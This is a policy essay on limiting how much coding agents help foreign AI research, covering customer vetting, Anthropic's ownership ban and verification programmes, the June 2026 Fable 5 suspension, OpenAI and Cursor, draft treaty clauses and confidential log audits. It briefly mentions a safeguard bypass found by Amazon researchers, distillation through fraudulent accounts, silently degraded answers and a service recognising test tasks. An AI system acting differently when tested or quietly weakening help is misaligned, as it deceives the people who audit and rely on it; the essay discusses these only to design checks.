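A provider that can't tell what a task is for can still find out who its customers are. It could decide once whether a customer gets full access, instead of checking each coding task. One way is to bar certain customers, such as large AI developers or companies that a particular state controls. Another is verified access, which gives everyone a restricted version and reserves the full one for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. A provider could also admit everyone but limit how much they use the agent, for example by capping how many agents each customer runs in parallel.

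The main argument for checking customers is that developers of the largest models are few and hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 10,000 chips about 290 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. Investors, cloud companies and electricity suppliers notice a project of that size. The provider can also spend days or weeks studying a company, compared with a few seconds for a request, and it can use company registers, job advertisements and published papers, which are not available to a classifier. A retailer that passes the check could train its recommendation model without any refusals.

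### Who counts as an AI developer?

A provider could borrow its definition of a frontier developer from recent laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines one as a developer that has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it used a threshold of $100 million in computing spending, but lawmakers later brought its definitions close to California's. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and covers developers that supply the European market. It exempts models made solely for scientific research.

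The table applies these thresholds to four invented organisations. The cloud company rents out chips and has trained its own model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The university is the one with 2,000 chips for language models. The state laboratory has secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for its own government. The start-up has raised $1 billion, rented 10,000 chips and sold nothing.

| Organisation | EU AI Act | SB 53: frontier developer | SB 53: large frontier developer |
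|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University | No, if the model is only for research | No | No |
| State laboratory | No | Doubtful | No |
| Start-up, before its first large run | No | No | No |
| Start-up, during that run | Only if it supplies Europe | Yes | No |

The results under New York's law would be much the same as under California's. The thresholds work well for the cloud company, though they would not cover it if it only rented out chips, even to customers training the world's largest models. The university's group would need about five months to reach the European threshold and four years to reach the Californian one.

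The laws miss the state laboratory because it sells nothing and supplies no market, yet it is the worst case for an agreement between states. Lawmakers sensibly looked at revenue to spare small companies the paperwork. A provider could ignore revenue and count only operations, but someone would still have to tell it about the run. The start-up probably needs a coding agent most in the year before its large run, while it is writing the data pipeline and the training software, but it is not yet a frontier developer under any of these laws that year.

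### Owners and headquarters

Anthropic has tried restricting customers by who owns them. Its terms already barred customers in China and some other regions, but companies from those regions kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to companies controlled from those regions, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters there (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic worried mainly about foreign military and intelligence services, but it also wrote that these companies could use its models to advance their own AI development.

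The rule could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which called it the first of its kind from a major American AI company. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms the rule could affect.

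Ownership is easier to check than purpose, but it can be unclear how to count indirect ownership. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Berlin. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 36 per cent of the Berlin firm, which is below the limit, but it still controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's wording about control probably covers this case, but a reviewer has to trace the chain of ownership to recognise it, and the owners may have registered their shares in somebody else's name.

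The rule is also a poor way to restrict AI research. It shuts out the payroll department of a Chinese-owned carmaker but admits a Canadian company building a frontier model, unless another of Anthropic's terms excludes it. It doesn't stop customers who lie, either. The regional ban already covered DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax when, according to Anthropic, they used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, so whatever Anthropic checked when it opened those accounts was not enough.

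### Barring foreign nationals

The American government tried a rule based on nationality in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary told the company to get a licence before providing either model to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), came after researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks.

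Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and also covered the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company switched off both models for everybody because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

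More time would have helped only partly. An email address and a credit card don't show citizenship, and even a passport may not settle whether someone counts as a foreign person under American export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the legal definition leaves out lawful residents of the United States. Companies also build models into internal tools and automated agents, so if 3,000 employees send requests through one tool, the provider may see a single customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every such connection, because a foreign employee might reach the models indirectly.

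The government soon switched from restricting access by nationality to restricting it by organisation. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the entities named in an annex, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A provider can check customers against a list of organisations, and each employer already knows who works for it.

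Nationality is a poor guide to what someone does with a coding agent. Under the June order, an American in Texas could in principle have used Fable 5 to build a rival model, while a Canadian in Toronto could not have used it to fix an invoice page. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A nationality rule meant to restrict AI research would likewise allow the American's work and block the Canadian's.

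Its legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long held, including in three published advisory opinions, that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. The Harvard essay similarly points out that a user who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or source code. Officials might respond that distillation lets users extract much of the model through its answers. Anthropic could still choose to refuse customers itself.

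The dispute over who could use Fable 5 ended with a stricter check on what they did with it. The model came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique Amazon had reported and which does so in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests from ordinary programmers during routine coding and debugging.

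### The sale of Cursor

Cursor is a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. In 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, bought Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX said in June that it had been "jointly training a model with Cursor" for the past few months, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor's owner was therefore training models to compete with OpenAI's, while Cursor's customers used the tool for every sort of programming.

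On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide it with future models, such as Astra, in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. Any system of customer checks needs a clause like this, because a customer can change owners after passing the check.

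Restricting a company is also a blunt measure when its customers do most of the coding. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that programmers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys. With that option, the withdrawal would have ended SpaceX's contract but only inconvenienced most programmers. But an engineer at SpaceX could presumably have opened an account too. IDC also called the withdrawal a competitive instrument, and OpenAI sells a rival coding agent, Codex.

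OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. It extended the access on 12 November without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, got access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* describes "stronger protections" on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company has published these protections, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI now checks for AI research use or only has a firmer promise. Clubic reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. If so, a provider may relax its restrictions on who can be a customer when the customer is large enough.

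Microsoft, Google and Amazon present the same problem as SpaceX, since they all train models and also employ many thousands of people to write other software. A provider that bars them entirely loses a great deal of harmless business, but giving them full access also supplies their AI researchers.

### Letting verified users in

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program suggests how a provider could treat parts of one company differently. Security professionals apply to use Claude for work that its safeguards would otherwise block, such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three levels of access:

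- **Defense Access** is for security teams and individual researchers, with a target of two days for a decision.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission. It covers up to 75 users, and the target is two weeks, although high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids. It covers up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

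An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Small testing firms that want Red Team Access but lack a recognised accreditation must meet further conditions, including a registration at least one year old, two testers with professional certificates and a recent test report or client reference. A front company could meet these conditions, but it would need a year's preparation and some real staff, which is far more trouble than opening another account with a false name.

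Once Anthropic has approved a large customer, the customer's own administrators assign the access to a workspace, a separate area with its own members, so a bank can give its security team more freedom than its web developers. Anthropic also restricts passing the access on. A security firm needs separate approval to do work for clients, and no approval is yet available for a product whose users can send their own requests to the model, which would be the most obvious way to resell access.

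Biologists had to wait longer for access. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. The programme had just enrolled its first participants. These researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that it shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2, as Mythos 5 did with Fable 5, so Anthropic does not have to train a separate model for verified users.

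It is hard to say how well the programmes work, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many applicants it turns away or how many approved users have abused their access. It warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked. It is also developing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which a foreign ministry might find easier to accept than the usual 30-day retention.

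Neither programme covers AI research, and copying them would be awkward. A certificate in breaking into computers is evidence that the holder does it for a living with permission, but a list of papers on training large language models is evidence that the applicant belongs to the group the provider wants to restrict. Applicants would therefore have to prove that they are not building a general-purpose model. A shop could probably do so by showing its sales, its cloud bill and the size of its machine learning team. A university group would find it harder and might need approval for a particular project.

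The workload seems manageable. If 20,000 organisations in a recipient country applied and each review took half a day, about 45 reviewers could finish in a year. Organisations that never train models would not need to apply if the restricted version handled ordinary code properly.

### Limiting the volume

Volume limits are attractive because the provider doesn't need to know what anybody is doing. They are common, but usually for other reasons. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, probably to share out scarce computing power. The closest government policy was a cap on AI chip exports to particular countries, which was part of the same Biden administration rule on closed models that the Trump administration dropped.

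A cap on simultaneous agents would do most to slow a laboratory that wants to run hundreds of experiments at once. Almost any limit would rule out Anthropic's roughly 30,000 simultaneous agents. But the cap is hard to set, because the same limit for every organisation could stop a bank before it stopped a laboratory. A bank with 5,000 programmers who each run two agents needs 10,000 agents, while a laboratory with 300 people who each run ten needs 3,000.

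A cap on each person works better. With two agents per person, the bank keeps all its agents, while the laboratory drops from 3,000 to 600. But the laboratory could recover the other 2,400 by borrowing the accounts of 1,200 other programmers, who would be easy to find in a country with 50,000. To enforce the cap, the provider would have to verify individual people and perhaps detect that the borrowed accounts all connect to the same cluster.

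Some of the most valuable help also requires very little usage. Claude diagnosed Anthropic's crashing training jobs in two hours, and any usage cap strict enough to prevent that would have left programmers without a useful agent.

### Checking both

A customer check and a task check fail in different cases, so a provider might do better with a light version of each. It could exempt verified shops, banks and hospitals from any classifier for AI research. It could give known model builders ordinary coding help in separate workspaces, but give their research teams no access. For everybody else, it could check only for work that ordinary companies hardly ever do, such as splitting a language model across thousands of chips.

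In the earlier example of a million coding sessions, only 14 per cent of the detector's flags were right at the higher false-positive rate. Suppose that verified customers account for 17,800 of the 19,800 permitted machine learning sessions and, because some of them cheat, for 20 of the 200 AI research sessions. If the provider runs the same detector only on the remaining sessions, it catches 144 of the 180 AI research sessions and wrongly flags about 100 others, so 59 per cent of its flags are right. Wrong flags fall by about nine tenths, while the share of all AI research sessions caught falls from 80 to 72 per cent.

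These numbers hold only if few cheats get verified. If a recipient's secret laboratory moved all its work into one approved company, the provider would catch none of it. To guard against this, the provider would have to review some verified accounts at random, verify companies again whenever they changed hands, and require customers to report when they rent many more chips. A public cloud company can confirm such an increase, but a government with its own data centre can leave it out of its report.

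Separate workspaces have a weakness that is harder to repair. An engineer on the payroll team can fix the data loader for a colleague who is training a language model. The customer check passes because the payroll team is verified, and the task check would pass too, because the agent sees only a job that hangs on 64 machines.

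## What could an agreement between states promise and check?

Customer checks and task checks both leave gaps, so states making an agreement have to accept that some help will reach model builders. The agreement can still specify what the recipient may always do with the agent, what the provider may refuse, and what happens when one side suspects the other. RUSI complains that AI companies now decide such things case by case, and asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied a level of access.

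### Seven clauses

The clauses below would answer those questions. The numbers are invented, and the two sides would have to bargain over them.

1. **Guaranteed uses.** The provider gives full help with websites, business software, databases, games, control systems and scientific computing. It also gives full help with machine learning models that do one job, such as ranking products or spotting fraud, and with small-scale adaptation of downloaded language models.
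2. **Restricted uses.** The provider may refuse help only with building pretraining pipelines for general-purpose language models, splitting the training of such models across more than 1,000 chips, designing chips for that training, and choosing or interpreting experiments meant to make such models more capable. If a request could be on either list, the provider helps.
3. **Notice.** Whenever the provider refuses a request, passes it to a weaker model or holds back part of an answer, it tells the user and names the item on the restricted list.
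4. **Ceiling on false positives.** In any quarter, the provider flags no more than 1 per cent of permitted machine learning sessions, and no more than 5 per cent for any one customer.
5. **Appeals.** The provider decides each appeal within two working days. If it is late, the customer gets full help with the task until the decision arrives.
6. **Updates.** A committee with equal numbers from both sides reviews the lists every six months. The provider can add an item in an emergency, but the item lapses after 90 days unless the committee approves it.
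7. **Remedies.** If the provider breaks its promises, the recipient gets money from a deposit held in a third country and may suspend part of its own limit on AI development. If the recipient cheats, the provider cuts off the organisation responsible, then the ministry or company that controls it, and the whole country only as a last resort.

The last sentence of the restricted-uses clause matters most. It lets the retailer repair its data loader, but it also lets a secret laboratory do the same. The opposite default would block both. A government that accepts the permissive default could ask for a lower cap on training to compensate. If it thinks the agents let the recipient get as much from 10^24 operations as it would get from 2 × 10^24 without them, the government could ask for a cap half as high.

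The agreement includes the deposit because a provider can switch off access in minutes, while a state that gave up its own AI programme would need years to rebuild it.

| Clause | Who could check it | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed uses | The recipient | Scores on a fixed set of coding tasks, and a log of refusals |
| Restricted uses | An auditor inside the provider | The classifier's instructions and training examples |
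| Notice | The recipient in part, and an auditor inside the provider | Identical requests from two accounts, and the settings of the running system |
| Ceiling on false positives | A joint auditor | A random sample of sessions, and visits to the teams that ran them |
| Appeals | Both sides | The times of each appeal and decision |
| Updates | Both sides | Dated versions of the lists |
| Remedies | An arbitrator | The findings of the other checks |

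Even the ceiling leaves room for dispute, because the auditor has to estimate the rate from a sample. Suppose the auditor samples 3,000 permitted machine learning sessions and finds that the provider flagged 18 of them, or 0.6 per cent. The true rate is then probably between 0.4 and 0.95 per cent, which is within the ceiling. With 25 flags, the range is about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, and the auditor can't tell whether the provider kept its promise. The clause should therefore say whether such a result counts as a breach, or require a larger sample.

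### Is the access feeding a model?

The provider and its government want to know whether the recipient is using the agents to build better models. The provider's flags are weak evidence, because a country with a small secret programme triggers hardly more of them than an honest country does. Evidence from outside the agents is better. The recipient could declare its data centres, its large training runs and the teams that work on them, and inspectors could compare the declaration with chip purchases and electricity bills.

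A declaration would also make the provider's records more useful. When an agent lists the jobs on a cluster, the provider may see the cluster's name. If an account registered to the payroll department keeps connecting to a declared training cluster, somebody can ask why. This would catch some of the engineers who help colleagues in other departments, but not those who paste the faulty code into their own sessions.

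Inspectors could also test the recipient's best general-purpose model every year against the one it had on the day of signing. They could easily measure any improvement, but its cause would be very hard to identify. The recipient may have bought chips, read published papers, started from a better open-weight model or had help from the agents, and probably did all four. I would therefore tie the remedies to acts that inspectors can prove, such as operating an undeclared cluster or carrying out a training run above the cap, rather than to proof that an agent contributed.

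Rented computing is the obvious gap, since a laboratory can train its model in another country. American export officials have begun to deal with this. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that may supply large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. It also limits supply through middlemen and extends the licensing rules to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule depends on the amount of computing power and the customer's identity, both of which are easier to establish than what an engineer meant by a request.

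### Is the recipient getting worse help?

The recipient has the opposite worry, that the provider is quietly giving it poorer answers. Anthropic did this to some users of Fable 5 for about two days. A service can also get worse without any plan to restrict it. Earlier in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), developers complained that quiet changes had degraded Claude Code.

The simplest check is a fixed test suite. A government agency writes 1,000 coding tasks with automatic tests, runs them on the day of signing and repeats them every month. If the agent's success rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent, the service has almost certainly got worse. Smaller declines are harder to detect, because two runs of 1,000 tasks can differ by about 3.5 percentage points through chance. The agency would need some 25,000 tasks per run to detect a fall of one point reliably.

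The provider can also recognise tasks that it has seen before. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it, and a provider could likewise change its behaviour when it recognises a set of coding problems. The agency can reword its tasks and mix them with ordinary traffic, but it has to keep writing new ones.

A broad suite would also miss a restriction as narrow as the hidden one on Fable 5. The agency should therefore concentrate on permitted work that closely resembles restricted work, such as data loaders that serve many chips, GPU routines for weather models and evaluation harnesses for chatbots.

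Comparison accounts help with this. The agency sends the same task at the same moment from an account in the recipient country and from one elsewhere that the provider doesn't associate with it. Suppose it tries 400 tasks and exactly one of the two accounts succeeds on 60 of them, with the recipient's account failing in 42 of those 60. If the provider treated both accounts alike, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

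Such a result may have an innocent explanation, since providers often test a new version on some of their users and the two accounts may be using different models. If the provider weakens the same kind of help for everyone, both accounts get equally poor answers and the comparison shows no difference. The provider's identity checks may also expose the second account, so the agreement should allow an auditor to register a few dozen accounts under cover names.

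An auditor inside the provider could settle most of these doubts. They could check which model serves the recipient's traffic, whether any software alters the requests or the model's internal numbers, and whether every such alteration triggers a notice. The auditor could also rerun a sample of the recipient's permitted requests with all the safeguards off, which no outsider can do, and compare the answers.

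Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed auditors of roughly this kind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated practices in training, deployment and safeguards, and report incidents. Access needs to be permanent because a provider could change the settings the day after a visiting auditor leaves. These evaluators are meant to protect the public from dangerous models, so they would need a separate mandate to check whether a foreign ministry gets the coding help it paid for.

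The auditors' mandate would have to be exact. RUSI points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it. An agreement could specify the systems, the number of auditors and the records they may copy. It could not easily protect the auditors from an order by the provider's government to keep quiet, so the recipient might insist on a monthly statement from them and treat a missing one as a warning.

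### Reading the logs without taking the secrets

Somebody has to examine a recipient's million sessions to show that they contain no AI research. Those sessions may contain unrepaired flaws in the tax system, the plans of a company that competes with the provider, or software for a missile. Few governments would hand these to a foreign company. The provider also has reason to keep its classifier's rules secret, because an auditor who reads them learns how to get around them.

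Confidential auditing tries to let a program read the logs without letting any person do so. It could work as follows:

1. Both sides read and approve the audit program, which sorts sessions and counts those on the restricted list.
2. A processor with sealed memory loads the program and issues a signed fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anybody altered a single line.
3. Both sides compare the fingerprint with that of the program they approved.
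4. The logs enter in encrypted form, and only the sealed program holds the key.
5. The program releases the count, perhaps rounded to the nearest 50, and nothing else.

Fingerprints can protect the logs as well. If the provider gives the recipient a fingerprint of each day's records, neither side can edit them later without the other noticing. An inspector who picks 50 sessions from last March can be sure that their records haven't been edited since, but not that the provider logged everything.

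A mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof can also show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the input data. With such a proof, nobody has to trust the processor. But for a large language model, the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so for now this method suits small programs.

None of this makes the classifier better at recognising AI research. A sealed program will still miscount if it can't tell the retailer's data loader from the laboratory's. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract data from sealed processors, and American companies design most of these processors, which will concern a wary recipient. The counts can leak information too. If only one ministry joined the scheme between April and June, the change in the total reveals something about that ministry.

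People would still have to read the doubtful cases. Inspectors cleared by both sides could do this on the recipient's premises and take away only a verdict on each session. Defence ministries may not accept even that. They could keep their logs closed if they stayed outside the guarantee and used an older model, or none.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have made a similar bargain over nuclear energy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. In return, these states let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

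The inspectors rely heavily on a piece of bookkeeping:

M = B + R − S − E

where B is the material at a plant at the start of a period, R is what it received, S is what it sent away, E is what remains at the end, and M is the material unaccounted for. A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 35 and ends with 104 is missing one kilogram. Measurement error can explain a small gap. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb.

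A retailer can send a copy of its repaired data loader to a laboratory and keep the original, so an inventory of code would not show a loss the way an inventory of physical material would. There is also no particular number of repairs that is enough to produce a model.

The peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology overlap, much as AI research and ordinary software engineering do in coding. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a weapon, and governments have argued for decades over how far Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects enrichment. But inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, while no instrument gives a comparable reading for a coding session. Most reactor fuel is enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons material to about 90 per cent.

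If inspectors check only what a state declares, the state can hide the rest. Before 1991, Iraq passed inspections of its declared nuclear material while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at sites that the inspectors visited. Many states have since accepted a further protocol that gives inspectors wider access. A state could cheat in the same way under an agreement on coding agents that audited only declared accounts.

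Mark and Scher offer a better comparison, in which chips are the fissile material and advances in algorithms are the nuclear science. Inspectors can count chips, seal them and measure the electricity they use. Knowledge is much harder to contain, although withholding it has sometimes worked. Mark and Scher describe how, before the Manhattan Project, physicists led by Leo Szilard kept some results out of the journals, including the finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a mistake in measuring graphite, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. This is a good argument for keeping advice on experiments on the restricted list, since one answer may help more than a month of debugging, but it gives little reason to restrict help with debugging.

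Buyers of nuclear fuel have also had to worry about losing their supply. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide fuel for India's Tarapur power station. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the export rules, American deliveries ended, and France took over. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that meet their inspection duties and cannot buy fuel elsewhere.

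The customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had no reserve of this kind. An agreement could place a copy of the model in a third country, to be switched on if the provider or its government cut the recipient off. Storing a model is riskier than storing fuel, because fuel is used up, whereas a thief could retrain a stolen model and anyone with the chips could keep running it. The copy would also be out of date within months. A standby contract with another provider, preferably one that a different government regulates, carries less risk. RUSI mentions that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend their service. That promise is useful, but a lawsuit takes months and Anthropic had about 90 minutes.

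### One provider acting alone

When one provider refuses a task, the recipient loses only the difference between that provider's model and the next best one it can get. RUSI reports that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. A recipient's engineers could use the restricted agent for ordinary coding and an open-weight model for the tasks it refuses. The provider would then lose business and some evidence, because the most revealing requests would no longer appear in its records.

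AI laboratories face the same difficulty in deciding how fast to move. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among them that progress may have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped. Refusing a customer works similarly. If OpenAI expects Anthropic to refuse, it can win the customer by helping, and if it expects Anthropic to help, refusing achieves nothing.

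Common rules would remove that temptation. If every provider used the same restricted list, a customer would gain nothing by moving, and providers could share information about a team that had split its work among them. Honest recipients would benefit too, since a retailer that had won an appeal with one provider would not have to repeat it with the next.

Competitors that agree on whom to refuse may break competition law, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. With a common list, a customer whom one provider wrongly cuts off may lose access to all of them at once, so recipients should want the appeals and supply clauses in place before they accept it. No rule can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A rule could cover future releases, but only if China agreed.

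### What governments and companies have proposed

The United States already has a programme that could carry common clauses. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security and applications. "Software engineering" comes first among its examples of applications. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups, whose packages American diplomats will offer from a "menu", as reported by Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's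 name for AI.)

The ownership rules in the April call apply to the sellers, who must not belong to a country of concern. Sellers must also identify end uses and customers that might raise export-control problems, but the call does not appear to separate ordinary coding from AI research. Chips and data pipelines are what a model builder needs. A proposal has a stronger case if its buyers are choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, but those buyers are also the most likely to turn to the competitor if their use is restricted. Buyers also have no assurance of supply, because selection does not guarantee an export licence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft and not as a way to approve deals that companies would make anyway. Conditions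 on AI research use would be one way to do that.

Other proposals concern the pace of the leading laboratories. "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development". The statement admits that the world lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not ask for a pause. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

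In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for laws requiring outside testing of models. The Decoder lists automated AI research among the four dangers that the tests would cover, and a government agency could block a model that failed. Such a test might show that a model is good enough at AI research to be dangerous, but the provider would still not know which customers' requests to refuse. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing the improvement of models and proposed the embedded evaluators. He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate first, then seek agreement with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips from China. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that the American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop China catching up. A recipient might see a long restricted list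 the same way, which is another reason to keep it short.

In September, China and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to cover methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same meeting, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China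 Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Even for the incident channel, it is unclear what would count as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the word would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

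None of these government and industry initiatives appears to define AI research use. MIRI's draft treaty defines restricted research, but its definition is meant for laboratory inspectors. Negotiators who wanted the seven clauses would have to write the two lists themselves.
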